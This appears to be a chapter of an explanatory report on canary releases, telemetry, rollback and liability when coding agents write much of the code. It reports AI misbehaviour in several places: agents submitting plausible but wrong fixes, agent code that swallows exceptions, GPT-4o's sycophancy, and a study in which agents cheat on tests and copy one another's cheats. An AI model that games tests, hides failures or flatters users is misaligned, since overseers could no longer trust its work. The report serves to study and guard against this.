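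The overcharge is €2 on almost any basket, because the code takes the 20% sale discount off a total that is already €10 too low. If 5% of the shop's 100,000 daily checkouts combine the two discounts, customers overpay by €10,000 a day. A larger canary would overcharge more people without revealing the error.

Ordinary telemetry records whether the program finished its work and how long it took. It can't record whether the result was right without a second source for the right answer, and most services have no such source for most of what they do.

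### Wrong but plausible output

Coding agents make errors that telemetry doesn't show. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gave four AI models 50 bug-fixing tasks from real open-source projects and let each model try every task five times. GPT-5 submitted a finished-looking fix on every attempt, so a dashboard that counted completed tasks would have shown 100%, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its fixes failed.

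Running the agent again and comparing the answers would not have exposed these failures, because the five wrong fixes for a task resembled one another far more than fixes for different tasks did. This suggests the model misread the problem the same way each time. Mehta also gave the models bugs that had already been fixed, and every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of runs.

Newer models have replaced those four, so the exact rates are out of date. But *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same program, found a similar weakness in more recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they failed more often at noticing errors than at repairing them. Of the stages where the agents tried to check every requirement, 45% still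 failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

### Silent data corruption

Data corruption is silent when a computer stores, moves or calculates a value wrongly and reports no error. Three bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025 came close to this, because its servers kept returning well-formed answers even though the processing behind them was faulty.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and picks one of the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate operation to find those candidates. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed version of the company's account, a latent bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips sometimes made this operation drop the most likely word. The model then picked another word and continued, so the user got a complete but slightly worse answer.

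A workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding this bug. Engineers removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

A separate misconfiguration on TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how traffic was distributed then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so a user could get several poor answers in a row.

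An average over all users can hide a routing error that affects few requests. Suppose users normally rate 5% of answers as bad, but 15% when the request went to the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 5.08%. Comparing the two kinds of server would reveal the difference, but somebody first needs a reason to split the data that way.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics all missed the decline in Claude's quality. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The team identified the bugs only after many users had complained publicly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Online complaints had jumped on 29 August, the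 day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the production system. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was more struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. If he is right, part of the problem was also a gap in the pre-merge checks.

Careful pre-merge checks can miss silent errors too. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. The agent still worked but became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by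 its own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after users reported problems.

Anthropic believes that bug also made requests miss the cache, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A rising share of cache misses in long sessions could have been an early warning if somebody had been watching that number and had known what it meant.

### Security and privacy holes

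Suppose an agent adds a page to an online shop where customers can look up an order. The page takes the order number from the web address but never checks whose order it is. It works for customers who open their own orders, but anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name and home address, and the server records another successful page view. The flaw produces no signal before someone exploits it, and often none afterwards. Telemetry could reveal someone who requests thousands of order numbers in a row, but it is unlikely to reveal someone who looks up a single neighbour's order.

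*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 confirmed cases in which agent-written code had a security weakness that the tests did not reveal. In 22 of them, the agent left out an entire protection that the task required but the existing code did not suggest, like the missing ownership check. In nine, the code could look secure on its own, but its safety depended on deployment conditions that the task never specified. In another four, the agent kept an existing insecure setting. These counts cover only confirmed failures, so they don't measure how much agent-written code has such weaknesses.

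A friendly tester who deliberately attacks the system, like the one who exposed the security hole at Snowflake, is more likely to find such holes than a canary release, because ordinary customers rarely try to break in.

### Failures that the health checks miss

Large systems keep spare machines to replace the ones that fail, which works only if the system can detect the failure. In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues described how faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud often escaped detection because the affected part was still partly working. They called these gray failures. *Gray failure* (2017), a review of their paper, quotes examples such as severe slowdowns, random packet loss and capacity shortages.

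In their 2024 conference talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang argued that subtle faults tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems. They consider the key feature to be "differential observability", which means that a system's users can suffer from a problem that its failure detectors miss. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service whose probes run inside the data centre and find it healthy, while customers outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall.

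The shop could have a gray failure on a single server. Every ten seconds, a health check requests a small test page from each server and takes any that don't respond out of service. One server returns the test page but has lost its connection to the payment company, so every checkout there fails. If the shop sends new customers to the least busy server, it may send more of them to the broken one, because requests that fail immediately leave that server less busy.

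The remedy is to measure closer to the user, for example by having a program outside the data centre buy a test item every minute. This covers only the purchases the program makes, so if it never uses a voucher, it won't detect a fault that affects vouchers.

### When users like the faulty version

Measuring what users think also misses some errors, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The fault was in the model's behaviour rather than in ordinary code, so the case is only an analogy for the shop. But any team that uses canaries would recognise the release process.

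Before releasing a model update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, had experts try the model, and then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the evaluations generally looked good and the A/B test users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April.

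The new version of GPT‑4o was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

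No part of OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on those same ratings, which it now thinks helped make the model too agreeable. The test was therefore poorly suited to detecting the problem, because a model trained to win approval tends to score well on measures of approval. A longer bake time could have made the results look more convincing, but they still would not have measured sycophancy.

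OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The version was in general use for only about four days, so its effects would be hard to separate from those of ChatGPT in general. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good.

### When the agent also writes the alarms

In the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, people at least chose the measurements. With unread code, the agent that writes a feature may also write its error handling, logs and alerts. If the agent mistakenly deducts the voucher first, it can also write a log entry that records €72 as correct and an alert that goes off only when the price differs from €72. The code, log and alert then agree because they all contain the same mistake.

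Error handling affects the telemetry most directly. In most programming languages, a failed operation raises an exception, which stops the program unless some code "catches" it. That code can report the failure, try again, or "swallow" the exception and carry on as if nothing had happened.

Suppose the shop's voucher service fails to respond to 1% of requests. The old code showed these customers an error page. The new code catches the exception without reporting it, treats the voucher as worthless and charges the full sale price. Failed checkouts drop by up to a percentage point, so the canary looks healthier than the baseline. A canary judge set to react only to increases would pass it. An unexplained drop in the error rate deserves investigation too.

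*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) looked for this pattern with an automatic scanner that searches for code that hides failures. In a typical example, a function tries to save data, logs a warning if the save fails, and returns "ok" anyway. Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The largest gap on any single check was in exception handling, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files had 185. Human-written code did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and several other checks were about even.

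Parris suggests that training causes the difference, because human raters penalize crashes more than poor results. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. Parris built the scanner, the comparison is observational, and some of the flagged code may ignore errors for good reason. In a smaller pilot, AI-written and human-written Python code had almost the same rate of serious findings.

An AI reviewer may not help much here. Parris also had a language model review three business-system files in which the scanner had found failures. For two of them, the model marked every check the scanner had failed as a pass. This test of one model on three files shows only that such a reviewer can miss the whole category of error.

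Vague error reports cause a related problem. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that code from older models commonly raised a generic exception, which reports only that something went wrong, where a specific one would have named the problem. Generic exceptions undo much of the benefit of counting errors by type, since a new fault is counted under the same type as all the others.

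Tests seldom reach error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests, or proposed changes, from five coding agents. Tests missed error handling most consistently, with miss rates of up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python.

The evidence on logging is more mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same open-source projects. Agents logged errors much as people did. In 58% of the projects, though, agents' changes touched the logging less often than people's did, and in about a quarter the agents wrote fewer of the messages that record normal steps. Those messages matter for silent errors, because the €72 will not appear in any error entry, but a routine entry recording "sale discount €18" could lead somebody to it.

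Asking for better logs had little effect in two small samples. The agents followed the logging instruction in five of the 15 tasks that came with one. In another 36 cases, the request for extra logging was in a project instruction file, and the agents complied in three, although some may never have received the file.

People made 72.5% of the later corrections to the agents' log statements, usually without mentioning it in a review. A team that stops reading the code also loses those corrections, so its telemetry may get worse just as the team starts to depend on it.

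### Are several agents several checks?

A team might have separate agents write the feature, the tests and the alerts. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1% when their misses are independent, but still miss 10% when they always miss the same errors.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents evidence that agents influence one another, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only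 honest work.

One sentence about how code is accepted could also prompt agents to cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An automatic rollout that accepts any change with healthy metrics follows a similar rule, and agents that know the rule might cheat too. This is an extrapolation, since Vaid tested cheating on tests and did not study telemetry.

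Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating, and a second warning nearly ended it in one experiment. Starting afresh also helped. A new agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated on the next problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if the predecessor had not.

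The agent that writes the shop's alerts should therefore work from the shop's rules, without access to the feature agent's code or notes. Using a different model may help less than one would hope, because some problem descriptions mislead several models in the same way. In Mehta's experiment, the overlap between GPT-5's and Llama 4's silent failures implies that Llama 4 failed silently on 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Chance alone would give about 12 or 13, because Llama 4 failed silently on 33 of the 50 tasks.

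### Measuring whether the answer is right

An invariant is a statement that should always be true, and a program can check it on every request. At the shop, a price should never be negative or higher than the undiscounted total. Checking this would catch the error with the €8 basket and the €10 voucher, but a price of €72 would pass.

A more useful invariant is that a €10 voucher should lower the bill by €10, or to zero if the bill is under €10. The check runs the discount calculation with and without the voucher, gets €72 and €80, and raises an alarm because the difference is only €8. Whoever writes this check has to know what a voucher is worth but does not need to read the code.

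The team also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Blocking the sale protects the customer from a wrong price, but a mistake in the check could then stop all sales. Letting the sale through with an alert is safer for the business, but any overcharge has to be refunded later. For many outputs, nobody can write an exact rule to check against. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys, which would catch stray Thai in an English answer but not a slightly worse answer in fluent English.

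Reconciliation compares records that separate systems have kept about the same events. It is good at finding swallowed exceptions, such as an order that the shop has marked as paid when the payment company has no matching payment. But it could easily miss the discount error. The order and the payment company's statement both show €72, and the voucher accounts match too, because the code did deduct €10. The mistake appears only when somebody compares the orders with the price list and the advertised terms, which show that goods listed at €100 should have €20 off in the sale instead of the €18 they received.

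A shop that reconciles its records every night would find the error after one day and about €10,000 in overcharges, or €100 if only 1% of customers had the new code. The two sets of records must be independent of each other, though. If the discount code also fills in the "expected" column, they will always agree.

User reports can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, and they exposed the bugs in both of the Anthropic cases. They are also slow and noisy. In the 2026 case, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Many people never notice a €2 overcharge, and someone whose address has leaked has no way of knowing. Customers are also less likely to report an error in their favor, such as the shop charging them €68 instead of €72.

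A team can also put someone who did not write the feature in charge of its telemetry. That person uses the shop's promises to its customers to decide what to measure, before seeing how the code works. Default health checks like Meta's cover things such as crashes and memory use, so they would not catch a wrong price. To catch one, the telemetry owner has to know the discount rule, or ask someone who does, and update the checks whenever the rule changes.

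## What can a rollback undo, and who bears the rest?

Suppose the online shop discovers its €2 overcharge ten days after the full release. The team turns off the feature flag, and within a minute new orders go back to the old pricing. But customers have already overpaid €100,000 on 50,000 orders, and turning off the flag doesn't refund them. A rollback restores the program, but the team has to repair the effects of what the program has already done separately, if they can be repaired.

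### What stays changed

After a rollback, the old version has to work with the data the new one left behind. The shop's old code stores one discount per order. If the new code replaced that field with two, one for the sale and one for the voucher, the old code may fail on every order placed during the rollout. Deleted data are harder to handle. Restoring last night's backup at six in the evening would lose the roughly 75,000 orders placed since midnight. To keep those orders, engineers would have to pick the deleted records out of the backup and merge them by hand.

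Payments are easier to correct. The shop can refund the €2, though it first has to work out who overpaid, and some of the cards will have expired. If the payment pushed a customer's account into overdraft, the refund doesn't cover the bank's fee.

A rollback cannot unsend emails. If a faulty version of a shop's software sent customers emails saying that the shop had cancelled their orders, some will have bought the goods elsewhere before the correction arrives.

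The harm from a leak depends largely on whether the person can replace the leaked information. A customer can change a password in a minute but can't change a home address or a medical history. The team can close the page that exposed the addresses, but it may never learn who kept a copy.

Physical harm is often permanent. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but hospitals had already cancelled operations, delaying treatment for some patients. Software that controls a drug pump or a car's brakes can injure someone before any telemetry reaches the team.

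### Designing changes so that they can be reversed

Teams can keep more of a change reversible by splitting it into steps. To replace its single discount field safely, the shop would change the database and the code separately, so that the old and new versions of the code can both use the data for most of the process.

| Step | What the shop does | Earliest code it can return to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds two empty fields, one for the sale and one for the voucher | Original |
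| 2 | Releases code that fills in all three fields but reads only the old one | Original |
| 3 | Copies the discounts on past orders into the new fields | Original |
| 4 | Releases code that reads the new fields but still fills in all three | Original |
| 5 | Releases code that stops filling in the old field | Step 4 |
| 6 | Deletes the old field | Step 5 |

The shop can wait as long as it likes between steps 4 and 5, and it should wait until it trusts the new code. After step 5 it can still go back one version, but the original code would no longer work properly because it would find no discount on recent orders.

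Even when the old code can read the data, it may misinterpret them. An order that combines both discounts has €30 in the old field, an amount the old code could never have produced for a €100 basket. The old code's refund calculation might treat the whole €30 as a voucher. A team that relies on rollback therefore has to test the old code on data from the new version.

Soft deletion protects against mistaken deletions. The program marks a record as deleted and stops showing it, and a separate task removes it for good after, say, 30 days. Until then, the team can restore the record by removing the mark. But every part of the program has to check for the mark, and new code that doesn't could show a customer's deleted address to somebody else. The shop also can't keep everything indefinitely, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances.

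A team can also delay effects outside the program. The shop could hold confirmation emails in a queue for ten minutes to give itself time to stop a faulty batch. Card payments already allow a longer delay, because a shop can reserve the money at checkout and collect it when the goods leave the warehouse. If the nightly comparison with the price list reveals the overcharge before then, the shop can avoid a refund by collecting €70 instead of €72.

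The delay helps only if it is longer than the team needs to detect the error, and some services can't wait that long. A stockbroker, for example, has to send its customers' orders to the market within moments.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a server that missed an update. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

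Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

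In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an older function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated that function. An order with that flag would go to the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server without it.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The stages offered little protection, because the new code presumably had no orders to process until the programme began, and the release then happened on a single morning.

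Starting at about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers. That restored the old version, so flagged orders still arriving started Power Peg on those servers too.

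The old version, which the team remembered as working, had been safe for years only because no orders carried the flag. It became dangerous once flagged orders began to arrive. A rollback is safe only if the old code can handle today's inputs, and Knight would have done better to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

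By the time the orders stopped, 212 parent orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

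Knight could not cancel the trades by restoring its software, because other investors had taken the opposite side. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges (SEC, 2013).

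### Who goes first, and does anyone ask them?

The investors who traded with Knight that morning had no part in its decision to release the code. Canary users often have no part in such decisions either. Most terms of service let a company change its product at any time, which is consent of a sort, but companies seldom tell people that they will get a version before everyone else.

Some companies choose the canary by how much an outage would matter. Cloudflare, which updates its Workers service for free customers first, sends changes to its least critical groups faster and more often than to its most critical ones.

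The argument for releasing to free customers first is that some group has to go first, and total harm is lowest when that group has the least to lose. Suppose a fifth of a company's customers are on a free plan and each canary contains 1% of all customers. A faulty release causes a short outage, which costs a free customer €1 on average and a paying customer €100. The average cost per canary customer is then about €80 if the company picks the canary at random, but €1 if it picks only free customers.

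Free customers may also have little reason to complain, because a release to everyone at once would have exposed all of them to the same fault. Income from paying customers keeps their free service running.

But compared with a random canary, each free customer's risk from a faulty release rises from 1% to 5%. With 50 releases a week, of which one in 1,000 is faulty, a free customer would experience a canary failure about once every eight years instead of once every 38. Paying customers would face almost no risk at that stage. Free customers take the extra risk every time, while most of the benefit goes to others.

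The price of a plan is also a poor guide to what its users have at stake. A small clinic or a volunteer rescue service may use a free plan because it can't afford a paid one. Visitors to its website have no agreement with the hosting company and probably don't know which plan the site uses.

The argument from total harm also depends on the kind of fault. A ten-minute outage harms a large business far more than a hobbyist, so releasing to free customers first greatly reduces the total harm. But a leaked home address may be just as serious for a free customer as for a paying one. If the harm per person is the same, releasing to free customers first changes who suffers it without reducing the total. This order is therefore easiest to defend for faults that a rollback can mostly undo.

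CrowdStrike's present system comes closer to consent, since the company tries updates on its own computers and then on those of volunteers. But volunteers may have newer machines or more capable IT departments than everyone else, so a fault that affects only old equipment could go undetected on their computers.

A company can also share the risk more evenly without asking anyone. If the online shop uses the same formula to choose customers for every feature flag, the same 1% always get new releases first. Including the feature's name in the formula gives each release a different first group. The shop could also tell customers about early releases, let them opt out and promise to refund any losses. The promise matters most for errors that customers are unlikely to notice, such as the €2 overcharge.

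### Delta Air Lines against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and sued the company in a Georgia state court that October. Its complaint, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without staged deployments" and installed it without Delta's "knowledge or consent".

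In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue. According to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), Delta may try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, which in Georgia means that it failed to take even slight care. Delta had alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge found this sufficient under the "indulgent standards" that apply at this early stage, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

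No court has yet decided whether releasing the update without stages was negligent. CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 describes the case as still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. If CrowdStrike had used a canary, it could at least have cited that as evidence of some care.

The dispute over consent is partly about the contract. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that CrowdStrike maintains its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's systems. The judge still let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim, because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates. That claim is narrower than one asserting a general right to refuse early updates, so a win for Delta would not necessarily help ordinary canary users.

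CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and say the airline refused offers of help, according to CRN. Even if Delta wins, its contract may limit what it receives. Jones reports in The Register that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions of dollars.

Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and their suit against the company failed. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had dismissed the suit in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Jones reports that another federal judge let some of the passengers' claims against Delta itself go ahead, including claims over refunds.

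CrowdStrike's own costs so far are small compared with its customers' losses. The legal note in its annual report, *Commitments and Contingencies*, and the later quarterly report together record about $196 million in outage-related expenses after insurance, up to April 2026. That is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for the largest US companies. The $196 million excludes concessions to customers, and some victims may have received money from elsewhere. United Airlines' insurer has told a court that third parties already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

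### What changes in the European Union on 9 December 2026

The European Union is about to make it easier for individuals to claim compensation for harm from faulty software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. An earlier EU text, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), explains that this holds however the maker supplies the software.

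The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December 2026", but the old rules cover products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out to change this to "after 8 December 2026". Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

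Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and its maker is liable for the resulting damage however careful the maker was. A staged rollout is therefore no defence in itself against a claim from someone harmed in the 1% stage, though it reduces the number of people who could claim.

Several provisions matter for software that its maker keeps updating:

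- **Later defects.** A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence for a defect in software under its control, including updates.
- **Undiscoverable defects.** A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a company could hardly rely on its own failure to read the code if an ordinary review would have found the fault.
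- **Evidence.** A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect, its causal link to the damage, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.
- **Contracts.** A maker can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability, so a clause about early releases would not remove a canary user's claim.

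A free product can also be covered if a company supplies it as part of its business. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity is exempt.

The directive excludes much of the harm described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes do not count. Delta could not have claimed under it, and neither could passengers whose only loss was a delayed flight. A €2 overcharge isn't covered either, so the shop's customers would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

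A user whose photo app destroyed years of family pictures would have a much better claim to compensation. If the company had used soft deletion and could restore the pictures the next day, there would be little to compensate.

### Approval before use

The directive provides compensation after the damage. Where a software error could kill people, regulators usually want evidence that the software is safe before anyone depends on it. For example, regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, an aircraft software standard whose requirements get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse.

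At the highest level, where a failure could cause a crash, the standard has 71 objectives, and 30 of them require a check by someone other than the person who did the work. Developers have to trace the code to written requirements and verify that it meets them, which in practice involves people reading it. They also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the shop's rule "the sale is on and the voucher is valid", that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

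The standard also requires developers to remove code that serves no purpose and, if they keep a function switched off, to have evidence that it cannot start by accident. Such a rule would have required Knight to deal with Power Peg years before the new code reused its flag.

Aircraft makers can't rely on a canary for this evidence, because the failures they have to rule out are too rare to show up in a small group of aircraft. A rollback also couldn't reverse an accident.

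Brokers in the United States have lighter obligations. The market access rule required Knight to have controls that would stop erroneous orders before they reached an exchange, and required the firm's chief executive to certify those controls every year. Knight's staff concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. The SEC found that the staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

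Even the much stricter process in aviation can fail if the requirements are wrong. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, and regulators had approved the aircraft. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed a total of 346 people. US regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

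## Do the safeguards hold when agents write most of the changes?

A team with coding agents may release dozens of changes a day, and each one needs its own canary, baseline and bake time. At that pace the rollouts overlap, which makes faults harder to trace and reverse even if the agents' code is no worse than what people used to write.

### Fifty changes under observation at once

The number of changes a team is watching at any moment depends on how often it releases and how long it waits:

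*changes under observation = changes released per day × bake time in days*

A team that releases 50 changes a day and watches each for a day has 50 under observation at any time. This follows from Little's Law (Little, 1961). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) uses the same law to explain why unfinished work piles up.

Most teams are far from 50. Data from August 2026 in Confident Commit, the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells automated testing, show that the median project ran its checks on the shared code about 1.7 times a day. The busiest 5% ran them roughly 18 times a day. Cloudflare deployed its Workers system 50 times in one week, or about seven times a day. If each deployment took a day to spread through the network, about seven would overlap.

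Suppose failures rise at the online shop while 50 changes are active, each behind its own feature flag. The team can find the faulty change by turning off 25 of them, checking whether the failures stop, and repeating the process on the half that contains it. This takes about six rounds, because six halvings can isolate one change among up to 64.

Each round of the search lasts until the telemetry shows a difference between the two groups. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary needs 5.6 hours to detect a rise in failures from 0.10% to 0.20%. Six rounds take 34 hours, during which another 70 changes would arrive. If the team splits all its traffic between the two groups, a round takes about seven minutes and the whole search takes about 40 minutes, but half the users are then exposed to whichever suspect changes are still on.

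Searching for a fault by turning off half the changes at a time works best when only one change is faulty. If 2% of changes are faulty, a set of 50 contains one faulty change on average, but has a 26% chance of containing two or more. If two faulty changes fall in different halves, failures continue whichever half the team turns off.

Some incidents have no single cause. Singer describes one in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*. On 24 June 2026, new podcast episodes took hours instead of minutes to appear on Spotify. A scheduled batch job was competing with the new episodes, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Undoing any one of these might have eased the delay without ending it.

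A team can avoid searching for the faulty change by giving every change its own randomly chosen canary and baseline. If each group has 1% of users and no user belongs to two groups, the canaries and baselines for 50 changes include every user, so no canary can expand unless groups overlap. Overlap is usually fine, because the other 49 changes affect a canary and its baseline about equally. But 50 changes make 1,225 pairs, and the two 1% canaries in each pair share only about one in 10,000 of all users, so an error that occurs only when two changes are combined will hardly ever appear until later stages.

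When each new version of a program includes all the earlier changes, the team can identify the faulty change by finding the first version that fails more often. But going back to the version before it also removes every later change. At 50 releases a day, if a fault takes six hours to detect, about 12 other changes will have followed it. The team must either lose those too or write a new change that removes only the faulty one.

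### A shorter wait, a bigger batch or a queue

Suppose the shop's team decides it can watch only ten rollouts at a time. Its agents still produce 50 changes a day, and the team wants to keep the one-day bake time.

| Choice | What the team does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter bake time | Watches each change for 4.8 hours | Slow and rare errors are more likely to get through |
| Larger batches | Releases ten batches of five changes a day | One faulty change sends four good ones back |
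| Queue | Releases ten changes a day | Another 40 changes join the queue every day |

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a canary release. Cutting the bake time from a day to 4.8 hours lowers the chance that the canary release triggers an error that occurs once in a million requests from about 10% to 2%.

Larger batches lead to more frequent rollbacks. If 2% of changes are faulty, a batch of five contains a fault about 10% of the time, but a batch of 50 contains one 64% of the time. At that size, the team would be searching for faulty changes almost every day.

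The queue keeps every change separate and fully observed, but after five days 200 changes are waiting, and a new one will not be released for 20 days. By then it may no longer fit the code around it. A queue therefore works only if somebody also tells the agents to make fewer changes.

Many teams seem to have drifted into deploying larger batches of changes. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares teams' results at their lowest and highest levels of AI use. At the highest level, each developer merged 16% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 51% larger. Deployments per week fell by almost 12%, although only about a tenth of the teams recorded them. If all three figures described the same teams, with the same number of developers, each deployment would contain about twice as many changed lines as at the lowest level.

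Spotify now schedules automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the software, so that someone who knows the system is there if a change fails. But this packs the changes closer together. If 50 changes, each with a one-hour bake time, go out over eight hours instead of 24, about six overlap at any time instead of two.

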